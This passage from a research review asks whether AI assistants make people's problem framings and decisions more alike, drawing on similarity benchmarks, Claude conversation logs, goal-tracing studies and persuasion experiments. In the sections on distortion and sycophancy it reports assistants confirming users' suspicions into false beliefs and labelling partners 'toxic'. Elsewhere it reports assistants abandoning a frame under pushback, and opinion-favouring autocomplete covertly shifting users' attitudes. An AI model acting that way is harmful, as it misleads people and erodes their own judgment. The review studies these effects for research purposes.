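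Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much of it comes from answering the same request.

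For the same reason, similarity scores would be a poor way to compare problem frames. "Your colleague is rude" and "your colleague has no other chance to be heard" would probably score as similar, although they call for different solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a method closer to counting frames, in which an LLM labelled what each answer compared time to, regardless of wording. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2 per cent used a river and 4.5 per cent used a thief, the next most common comparison. In 750 answers from 15 other models, 80.5 per cent used a river. Among the answers in this second group that settled on one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, by a formula that gives rare categories slightly more weight than the one used earlier for frames. That is very little variety, but time was among the least varied of the 12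 topics they tested.

Neither group had usable human answers to the same requests. The river of time is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but did not use the results as a baseline because they suspected LLMs had written most of the answers.

In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to 22 LLMs and 102 people. The LLMs' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. This direct comparison is better evidence that LLMs are more alike than people are, although the tests require unusual ideas, which people seeking advice usually don't ask for.

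Explanations and lines of reasoning are closer to frames than metaphors are. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that LLMs offer. In the two domains they tested, leading models often gave only a few standard answers when many were valid.

### Chatbots compared with web search

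For many questions, the realistic alternative to an assistant is a search engine. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 LLMs on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They put each topic into 200 differently worded prompts, split the answers into about 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of claims on each topic in the LLMs' answers and in the top 40 Google results.

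Google search averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied LLM, averaged 2,621, so search was 18.7 per cent more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.7 per cent as GPT-5's shortfall, which is about 16 per cent. Wright and colleagues treat the gap as a minimum because their sample captured a smaller share of what search offered than of what the LLMs offered.

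The gap also seems to be closing. Variety rose from one generation of models to the next in most families, though not in Qwen. Giving models web pages to draw on made their answers about 70 per cent more varied on average. Large models were about 20 per cent less varied than medium-sized ones, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily offer a wider range.

These figures describe the range available to a whole population that asks in many different ways, so they are relevant to homogenization. They are less informative about any one person, since few people read 40 search results or ask an assistant about democracy 200 times. If most searchers read only the first two or three pages, they may also end up with much the same information. The figures measure claims rather than frames, and people who have read the same facts can still define their problems differently.

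### Why the answers are alike

The usual explanations are that LLMs learn from much the same text, that companies tune them towards answers people prefer, and that the models choose their words too predictably.

Models from different companies may produce the same phrases because their training data overlap or because they were trained on text that other LLMs wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest both causes but couldn't test them because the companies keep the details of their training private. Wright and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the training text matters. On topics tied to particular countries, the LLMs' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language for five of the eight countries compared, and significantly worse for none. However, Wright and colleagues asked their questions in English, which may have contributed. They suspect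 that large models are less varied because they memorise more of their training text.

After this initial training, companies adjust a model using ratings of its answers, a step called preference tuning. They often use a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which answers people will like. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer in a test set and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores and ratings agreed less when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could teach an LLM to favour one of several equally good answers, but they did not train a model to test this.

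Cheng and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the preference data. The preferred answers were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones, but they did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing (18 per cent of preferred answers to advice requests and 19 per cent of rejected ones). Preference tuning may therefore explain some of the soothing tone, but this is evidence against it being the main reason assistants accept the user's framing.

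An LLM writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking one, and developers can make those picks more or less random. If predictable picks were the main reason answers are alike, more randomness should help. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a method designed to add variety, at a very random setting. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 81 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the human evaluations run by min-p's inventors provided no evidence that it adds variety, so we can learn little about other methods from its failure.

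Changing the wording of the request worked better. On average across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 per cent of the answers that an LLM could classify. That share fell to about 35 per cent when the model was told to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most LLMs would choose. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more of the answers could not be classified. New wording can therefore make the most common idea less dominant, but it is unclear whether it brings in new ones. Developers can also train models for variety, which the section on assistant design covers.

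### What tests of output leave out

Most of these tests send the same request many times, whereas real users describe their own colleagues, history and worries, so real answers should vary more than the tests suggest. The tests also tend to stop after one answer, while a user can object or ask for another view.

More seriously, none of this work measures how alike the reframings are. ELEPHANT records whether an answer questioned the user's framing, but not what it offered instead. Jiang and colleagues sampled from requests that were mainly for creative writing, which made up 58 per cent of their full collection. An assistant that questions 12 per cent of framings could suggest something different each time or keep telling people that they need to communicate better. Cheng and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could sort the alternatives in the answers that questioned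 the user's framing into categories and compare the effective number for LLMs with the number for people.

Testing an LLM's output also can't show whether anyone adopts what it offers. None of the 3,027 people whose requests went into ELEPHANT had to decide what to do with the LLMs' replies. An answer that doesn't reframe the problem can still change what someone does, and Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which validation made people less willing to apologise.

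## Who sets the goals in real conversations

Logs of real conversations contain the user's own description of the problem, the assistant's answer and, unlike tests of AI output, any reply from the user. Researchers can therefore see who proposed a goal and sometimes whether the other party adopted it.

*Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, describes a participant, Tulip, who felt behind and therefore guilty about resting. The AI replied that "Rest isn't laziness; it's refueling" and that Tulip was not behind, which reframed a problem about falling behind as one about burning out. Eleven participants had asked for advice outright, and much of what they received was general psychology or familiar techniques, such as dividing a large problem into small steps. Advice this general would suit many people with different troubles, which is one way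 similar frames could spread, but a single conversation can't show how often that happens.

### How many people ask for advice

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In 37,657 of these, about 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these requests, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Requests for relationship advice were therefore only about 0.7 per cent of the 639,000 conversations.

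An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the advice conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. These rates are far below the rates at which assistants accept the user's framing in benchmark tests. Both findings can be correct, because an answer can be frank and still accept the user's framing.

People also argued back in 21 per cent of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas, and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. An assistant can therefore offer a new frame in one reply and abandon it in the next, and a test that stops after the first reply would count that reply as a successful challenge.

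Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same person differently. It explained that the messages were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, which moved the problem from the messages to the anxiety. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were generally better at seeing past a person's initial framing. If so, newer assistants may reframe more often than older logs suggest.

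### Reframing in 308,210 conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) counted reframing directly. They started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and used an LLM to select the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude then labelled how the assistant had responded to the user's values in each one.

The percentages for the six kinds of response must be shares of all the subjective conversations, because they add up to 64.3 per cent, which is exactly the share of subjective conversations that contained values to respond to. Huang and colleagues introduce the percentages with the phrase "When human values were present", which could suggest that Claude reframed the user's values in 6.6 per cent of only those conversations. The last column below converts the percentages to shares of the original sample.

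| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations (%) | Share of all 700,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2 | 12.4 |
| Mild support | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Reframing | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| No values to respond to | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Mostly factual, so not labelled | – | 56.0 |

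Claude reframed the user's values in about 20,300 conversations, or 2.9 per cent of the sample. Among conversations where there were values to reframe, the share was about 10 per cent. At the average rate, someone who has one conversation a day would see about ten reframings a year. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 million conversations a day as a conservative estimate for a chatbot. At that volume, 2.9 per cent would be 2.9 million conversations a day, assuming that other assistants reframe as often as Claude did in early 2025.

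Huang and colleagues' reframing label is broader than the definition used here, because it applies not only when Claude acknowledges a concern and turns it in another direction but also when Claude merely adds a new perspective. It also leaves out some reframing, because it concerns values. Someone who asked about a slow elevator and was told to install mirrors would probably be counted as having expressed no values. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 90 per cent of the 80 conversations they checked. Many of their doubts concerned degrees of support or resistance, so the reframing label may be more accurate than that, but the true share of reframing could still be well above or below the reported 6.6 per cent.

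Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. The users often expressed values such as honesty or self-improvement, and Claude responded with values such as emotional validation. Across relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared much more often than chance would predict. Cheng and colleagues also found boundaries among the stock phrases in LLM advice, which is some reason to think Claude brings the same idea to many different relationships. But Huang and colleagues report how strongly healthy boundaries are associated with relationship advice, not how often they come up in it. They also did not record whether the user or Claude raised a value first, and some users bring up boundaries themselves.

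Claude's values were more concentrated than its users'. Its most common value, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4 per cent of the subjective conversations, while users' most common value, authenticity, appeared in 3.8 per cent. This is weak evidence of a narrowing influence, because Huang and colleagues counted both the values Claude stated and those it implied, but only the values users stated. Claude's other leading values were professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, which describe how it does a job rather than how a user should define a problem.

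In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reduced the thousands of values to a few axes, based on which values tend to appear together. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study used 309,815 conversations from May 2026 and found systematic differences among three newer Claude models and between languages. The language differences could keep some variety between populations, even if people within each population heard similar advice.

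### Tracing a goal to its source

Kim and colleagues took a closer look at individual conversations. Their method, COTRACE, divides the credit for a goal between the user and the assistant. An LLM does the judging in four steps:

1. It goes through the conversation four turns at a time and breaks each message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or supplying a draft. It identifies the outcomes the two sides are working towards, and marks each action as shaping a goal, carrying one out or doing neither.
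2. For each outcome, it extracts the requirements and records which action created each one and any later change to it.
3. It takes the earlier turns that are similar in meaning to the one that created the requirement, and judges whether each action in them had a direct influence, an indirect influence or none.
4. It scores each influence and adds up the scores for each side. The action that created a requirement scores five, and an indirect influence scores between one and three.

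Suppose a user planning a day in Manhattan asks for a relaxed pace, and the assistant adds a rest stop after lunch. The assistant gets five points for creating the requirement. If the judge rates the user's request as a medium-strength indirect influence, the user gets two points. The assistant then has five of the seven points, or about 71 per cent of the credit for the rest stop.

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 publicly shared conversations covering writing, programming, data analysis and planning. Users made 75 to 89 per cent of the contributions that shaped goals, depending on the task, and LLMs made 11 to 26 per cent. The LLMs did nearly all of the work. They rarely set the overall outcome, but they created 33 per cent of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis.

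One author checked samples of the judge's decisions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of them at each step. When the judge was wrong about influence, it usually credited the wrong side. In some cases, the user stated a broad goal and the assistant worked out the specific requirements, but the judge gave most of the credit to the user. The share of requirements traced to the assistant also depended on the judge. It was 37 per cent with GPT-5.2, the main judge, and 77 per cent with a small Llama model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely than the Llama model did about how much users had shaped each conversation. The broad pattern also held when Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30 per cent of the judgments.

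COTRACE would still miss many reframings because its instructions tell the judge not to treat advice as a requirement. If an assistant suggested that a quarrel with a colleague was really about how the meetings work, COTRACE would not record it unless the user or the assistant turned it into a new outcome or condition. None of the four tasks was personal advice, where *Values in the Wild* found reframing to be especially common. The figure of 11 to 26 per cent therefore applies to work in which people often arrive with a fairly clear goal.

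### Influence without a proposal

An assistant can also shape a goal without proposing one. Kim and colleagues call this indirect influence. For example, a user reads a draft itinerary, notices that it involves a lot of walking and asks for less. The user added that requirement, but might never have thought of it without the draft.

Kim and colleagues found 11 recurring patterns of this kind. To see which were common, they sorted 30 requirements that users had created under an assistant's influence. In 18, the user was reacting to a draft, plan or other material from the assistant, while in only three, the assistant had steered the user by offering options or inviting a next step.

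This resembles anchoring, since the user starts from the assistant's version and adjusts it. It also resembles the design experiments in which people who saw an example copied its features. If many users start from similar drafts, their corrections may be similar too, or they may differ because each person notices what is wrong for them. Kim and colleagues did not compare users who had received similar drafts.

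### Chat systems and agents

Kim and colleagues compared the shared chats with logs from agents, systems that use tools and act without waiting for each instruction. Although agents act more independently, they set a smaller share of the goals. They created 5 per cent of the requirements in academic writing, against 33 per cent for the chat systems. The figures were 6 and 47 per cent in data analysis, and 18 and 38 per cent in planning.

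The likely reason is that chat systems talk more. A chatbot that announces a plan before acting states conditions as it does so, and in Kim and colleagues' simulations, requiring an agent to announce its plan raised its share of the requirements. But COTRACE counts only stated requirements. If an agent books a hotel near the station because it assumes that short journeys matter most, it has decided part of what makes a good trip, but the log won't include that requirement if the agent never mentions it.

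The low share for agents may therefore mean that they leave goals to the user, or that they set more goals silently. The agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much weaker than current models. Newer agents work longer between messages, so they have more chances to make silent decisions.

### What users notice

People may not realise how much an assistant has contributed. Kim and colleagues asked ten students, in five pairs, to plan one trip with an LLM and another with their partner. The students rated their own and the LLM's contributions on a five-point scale, then rated them again after seeing COTRACE's analysis of their own conversation.

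The largest change was in the students' ratings of their own part in carrying out the plan, which fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of the LLM's part in carrying it out rose by 0.5. Their ratings of the LLM's part in shaping the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, leaving the overall average 0.4 points lower. The study suggests that people judge an assistant's influence on their goals poorly, but not that they generally underestimate it. It can't settle the question because it had only ten people and no group that rated twice without the analysis, and the students may simply have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen.

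Nine of the ten said the analysis had shown them something they had not noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions", though the same student doubted that the LLM's suggestions of summit and rooftop views were important enough to count as influence.

The students also described differences between their partners. One received "a lot of pushback" from the human partner, and another said the partner's questions had made them revisit their initial goal. A friend who questions a plan may therefore reframe a problem more than an assistant that carries the plan out. If people replaced such friends with assistants, they might keep more of their first frames, and those frames might be narrower as a result.

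### Different goals, similar details

The logs suggest that problem definitions could become more alike even with little reframing, if people keep their own main goals while assistants fill in similar details.

Suppose every trip plan has ten requirements and an assistant supplies four of them, close to the 38 per cent that Kim and colleagues found in planning. If it supplies the same four to everyone, any two travellers will share at least those four, even if one wants to see museums and the other wants to eat well. The numbers are illustrative, and giving everyone the same four would be an extreme case.

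Enough added details can change what a problem is about, even if no single one does. A traveller who first wanted a full day in Manhattan may come to insist on a rest stop, a famous view and a short ride back to the hotel. They would then reject plans they would have accepted at the start, so by the test described earlier their problem has changed. If assistants tend to add the same conditions, many people's ideas of a good trip could become more alike, even though nobody suggested a different goal.

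Kim and colleagues found partial support for this. In programming and data analysis, some kinds of requirement, such as checks for errors and assumptions about the technical environment, came mainly from the LLMs. Programs might become more alike as a result, but few users would mind if the shared details were good practice. In writing and planning, the LLMs' requirements were mostly of the same kinds as the users' own. That is some evidence that assistants don't impose foreign standards, although it rests on inspecting a plot rather than on a formal test. People's requirements could still converge, because a few could become far more common even if the overall range stayed the same.

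Some users resist generic details. One student complained that the chatbot's answers were generic, while the places they found with their human partner were personal. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of how people plan with ChatGPT, a participant asked for a plan for a trip to Japan, then objected, "Your plan is very general; I have many preferences". ChatGPT asked questions, and the two later settled flight routes, hotel safety and a budget. Generic details are therefore most likely to remain where people have no strong preference or don't bother to object.

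Nobody has yet checked whether the details are the same for different users. The 638 conversations come from a public dataset, so researchers could collect those with similar outcomes and calculate the effective number of requirements separately for users and LLMs. If the two sets of requirements were similar in size, a lower number for the LLMs would be evidence of this kind of homogenization.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

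Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs or value judgments that were not truly their own, or lead them to act against their values. They distinguished the risk of each harm, which can be judged from the conversation alone, from confirmed cases, in which the user wrote something showing that the harm had happened.

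Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Personal subjects were riskier. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent for software development.

Sharma and colleagues found even fewer confirmed cases, with distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people had come to believe in conspiracies against them and had ended relationships or confronted others. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". There were no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

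The false beliefs mostly grew when users brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it and the users built on it. This is the most harmful form of accepting a user's framing, but it probably makes people's frames more extreme rather than more alike, because each person develops their own story.

In risky value judgments, by contrast, users nearly always asked for the verdict and seldom disputed it. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people to leave. Someone who starts by describing a string of arguments and ends up seeing their partner as a narcissist has adopted a new frame, and others can easily adopt the same one because there are few such labels.

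It is therefore surprising that Sharma and colleagues confirmed no distorted value judgments, but such cases are hard to detect. They could see only one conversation at a time, and usually learned of a problem only if the user recognised it before that conversation ended. Someone who sends a message that goes wrong has a reason to come back and complain, but someone who borrows an opinion of their partner may never have one, and if they have fully adopted the opinion, they will think of it as their own. Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

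Their other data support the same conclusion. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they report that those with confirmed distortions of value judgment received fewer positive ratings than average, so the set must have included some confirmed cases. Conversations that carried only a risk of distortion received more positive ratings than average, so a positive rating is weak evidence that a user's judgment remained their own.

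Even perfect detection of distortion would not measure homogenization. A person who gladly adopts an assistant's view of their problem and never regrets it has not suffered a distortion by this definition. But if millions of people adopted the same view, problem definitions would still become more alike. Adoption of assistants' views could therefore be more common than the rates of confirmed distortion.

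### No record of the "before"

None of these logs contains what the user thought before the conversation. The first message is the closest substitute, but people write it for the assistant and may leave out a lot. An earlier conversation with an assistant may also have influenced it. Someone who asks how to set boundaries with a sister may have picked up the idea from an assistant the week before, but in a log of the second conversation it would look like the user's own. The logs would therefore hide influence that builds up with repeated use. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

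The samples have different weaknesses. The 638 conversations came from people who chose to share them. Kim and colleagues kept only those in English with at least eight messages and a coherent topic, which favours long collaborations over quick questions about a friend. Anthropic's samples are random and much larger, but cover only Claude's users. Claude also classified its own conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased towards classifying its own behaviour as helpful.

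Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, followed computer science students through a four-month project and had them state an intention before each conversation with a chatbot. The suggested intentions were kinds of help, such as generating code or debugging, so they don't show how the students understood their problems. Researchers could use the same procedure to have people write down what they think the problem is before a conversation and again afterwards.

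## Experiments on defining problems and deciding with an assistant

Experiments can record people's views before they talk to an assistant, which logs of real conversations don't, and can leave a randomly chosen group to work alone. The ideal experiment would have people bring their own problems, ask what each problem was about before and after the conversation, and count the frames in each group. No published study seems to do all of this. Shin and colleagues asked for problem frames but did not check how alike they were, and the experiments that did compare people looked at their values or decisions.

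### Reframing with GPT-4o

Shin and colleagues recruited 456 people online, nearly all with design experience, and gave each person one of three everyday problems. In one, an office's tradition of eating lunch together is breaking down because the staff has grown and people can't agree on where to go. Participants had to find two alternative frames, each giving a way to see the problem and the sort of solution that would follow. One person treated the lunch problem as a game in which colleagues earn points for trying places and voting on the next one. Another treated it as a question of taking turns and suggested a schedule. Raters found both frames useful but only the first novel.

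Some participants worked alone, and the rest used GPT-4o in one of three ways. One group pressed a button to receive finished frames. Another received material for each step of Dorst's nine-step method, such as a list of people with a stake in the problem. The last group talked to ChatGPT however they liked. Shin and colleagues discarded careless answers and kept one frame from each of 280 people, 62 of whom had worked alone. Fifteen participants who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the frames without knowing which had involved an LLM.

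The LLM users' frames were neither more novel nor more useful, however they used the LLM. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference but might have missed a small one. Of the 218 LLM users, 93 described trouble building on the LLM's ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel (31 people) or were repetitive (14).

Among LLM users, the skilled group, who answered at least three of the five quiz questions correctly, produced frames that were 12.5 per cent more novel than the others'. Shin and colleagues conclude that LLMs widen the gap between skilled and unskilled designers, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 18 of the people who worked alone were in the skilled group, so a gap of the same size could exist among people who worked alone without reaching statistical significance. Showing that LLMs widen the gap would require directly comparing the gap among LLM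 users with the gap among people who worked alone.

If the widening is real, it matters for homogenization. Shin and colleagues suspect that the less skilled designers struggled to get beyond the LLM's first suggestions. Most people who ask an assistant about a difficult colleague have never studied reframing either, so they may be more likely to keep the first frame they see.

Shin and colleagues did not measure how similar the participants' frames were. The raters judged novelty by comparing each frame with the original problem, not with other people's frames. If 50 people had all reframed lunch as a game, each could have scored well. So although novelty was the same with and without an LLM, the variety of frames could have fallen a lot, a little or not at all.

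The button-pressing group seems most likely to have lost variety, because everyone with the same problem used the same standard prompt, although all but nine of them asked for new frames at least once. To check, someone who didn't know which group each frame came from could sort the 280 frames into categories and calculate the effective number of frames for each group. But only about 20 people worked alone on each problem, so only a large difference would be detectable.

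The participants also had unusual reasons to look for variety, because Shin and colleagues told them to reframe the problem and promised a bonus to the best tenth. Someone with a real problem is more likely to stop at the first frame that makes sense. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models. Current models may suggest better frames, but not necessarily more varied ones.

### A shared shift in values

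Rahman and colleagues did compare people with one another in the experiment where participants discussed other people's dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In one dilemma, a person has been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. The LLMs' instructions did not mention any values.

The temporary shift towards personal interests was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, relative to the group that read a fixed AI-written text. Nearly all of it came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, which covers goals such as achievement. Their raw ratings of concern for others changed little, and any drop was mostly relative to their other ratings.

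Psychologists arrange values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. The average movements of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini groups around this circle differed by only about 10 degrees. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the choice of assistant made so little difference because of a Western leaning that earlier tests have found in the output of several companies' models, but they did not test this explanation.

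Changing which considerations feel important to people is close to changing how they frame the problem. Someone who sees the job offer as a career decision will look for different solutions from someone who sees it as a decision about a relationship. However, Rahman and colleagues did not score what people recommended, so we don't know whether those who had talked to an LLM were more likely to tell the person to take the job.

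The conversation groups also spent about 12 to 14 minutes on that round, compared with nine in the reading group. Some of the shift may therefore have come from the conversation making people spend longer on the dilemma, rather than from anything the LLM contributed.

The lack of convergence is less reassuring than it seems because the comparison group also read AI text. Everyone in the reading group who had the same dilemma read the same passage, and their advice clearly resembled it. So LLM users' advice did not become more alike than the advice of people who had all read the same AI text. Comparing LLM users with a group that saw no AI text in that round would have been a stricter test.

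There are still signs that the conversations preserved some differences in people's advice. Participants' advice resembled their own conversations even after Rahman and colleagues set aside what the LLM's replies to different people had in common. People had asked different follow-up questions, and some of those differences carried over into their advice.

However, the range of ideas within each piece of advice may have narrowed. Rahman and colleagues measured how much the sentences in each piece differed in meaning. The sentences were more similar after a conversation with ChatGPT. They were also more similar after conversations with Claude and Gemini, but those differences could be due to chance. The difference had disappeared by the next task. A person might therefore consider a narrower range of ideas while the group remains as varied as before.

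### People with opposite leanings

In a larger experiment, people's decisions converged without shifting much in a common direction. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. The set included estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market, choosing how to invest, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After reading about a decision, participants said which of two directions they leaned. They then either decided alone or first talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

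The chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the considerations on each side of every decision and had another LLM mark which ones came up. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning. They also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom expected such a chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

Among people who decided alone, those leaning towards the higher option and those leaning towards the lower one made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A conversation with the assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The first group moved down by 0.11 and the second moved up by 0.10. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the change was statistically clear in only ten, even by a lenient standard.

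The reduction of a fifth applies only to the distance between the averages of the two camps, and most of the variety in people's choices lies within each camp. If the camps are equal in size and the total variance of choices starts at 1, the original gap of 1.03 contributes (1.03 / 2)², or about 0.26, and the narrower gap of 0.81 contributes about 0.16. If differences within the camps stay the same, the total variance falls to 0.90, which makes the overall spread only about 5 per cent smaller. Those differences could also have changed in either direction, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

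Conlon and Schwardmann then made the chatbot more sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. The share of supporting considerations rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is the best experimental evidence so far that an assistant that agrees with its users preserves the differences between them. It also implies that making assistants less sycophantic could make people's decisions more alike.

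Ordinary assistants may make people converge at least as strongly as the standard chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but 73.5 per cent were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, with no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

The experiment provides limited evidence about problem frames. Every participant received a predefined decision with a fixed set of answers, so nobody could conclude that they should be deciding something else. The researchers also supplied an opening message that stated which way the person was leaning. Some people might never tell an assistant that, which could change both how sycophantic it is and what it argues. Conlon and Schwardmann add that sycophancy could entrench people more on subjects tied to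 their identity, such as politics or conflicts between groups.

### When becoming more alike is learning

Two people may disagree because one of them has the facts wrong. If an assistant corrects the mistake, their views will become more alike, and it would be odd to call that a loss.

Some of the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment probably happened because people learned something. Seven of the 30 decisions had an objectively correct answer, and on those the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People with opposite leanings also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. Longer conversations made no difference. These patterns fit this explanation, but they are only correlations because the researchers did not control which facts came up.

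Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people can learn from a chatbot that favours their side because they expect flattery and allow for it. For example, if a friend who praises everything you cook suggests a bit less salt, you learn more from the suggestion than from the praise. In the same way, people who discount the chatbot's support will give more weight to the few objections and facts that remain. A chatbot that flatters more than its users expect would then mislead them, because they would discount its support too little. Consistent with their explanation, people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often. But frequent users differ in other ways too, so this difference alone can't confirm the explanation.

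The other 23 decisions had no correct answer, and the convergence was no weaker. In the decision about sending money to a stranger, the stranger receives double the amount, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it gets lost, so each dollar sent is worth $1.80 to the stranger on average. Someone who planned to send little because they overestimated the risk might send more after an assistant explained this. Someone else who planned to send little because they believed they owed strangers nothing might send more only because the assistant kept returning to generosity. Both could end up sending the same amount, but only the first would have corrected an error, while the second would have given up part of their own view.

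Participants became more confident in their decisions on both subjective and objective tasks. We can't tell from this whether they had corrected mistakes or given up values, since people may be equally confident after either. A better test would give some people only facts, and others the same facts plus considerations about what matters. If the facts alone produced most of the convergence, it would be less worrying.

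Problem frames are mostly more like the second kind of decision. Several frames can be workable, as with the slow elevator, so a population that settles on one has not necessarily found the right answer. But some frames rest on errors. Suppose several people think a colleague is rude for interrupting on video calls, and an assistant mentions that a delay in the sound often makes people talk over one another. If they check and find that this is the cause, they will have one fewer frame among them because they corrected a mistake. If the assistant had instead told them all to set boundaries, the effective number of frames would have fallen just as much, but no mistake would have been corrected. Interpreting that number therefore requires some evidence about why people changed their minds.

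### Suggestions that take a side

An assistant can also influence people while it helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. As two groups typed, GPT-3 suggested continuations that they could accept by pressing a key. A hidden instruction made the suggestions favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. A control group wrote without help.

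In each sentence they wrote, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

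Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations among those with the favourable assistant, and by 0.19 in the opposite direction among those with the critical one.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Those who received AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone.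 The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. It was also larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing.

The second experiment had a proper baseline because the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. They then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that favoured one side. People moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

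The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes people's attitudes as having "converged toward the AI's position". In the terms used here, that is a common shift, which would make people more alike only if those furthest from the assistant's position moved most. The second experiment recorded each person's starting point, so its data could show whether they did.

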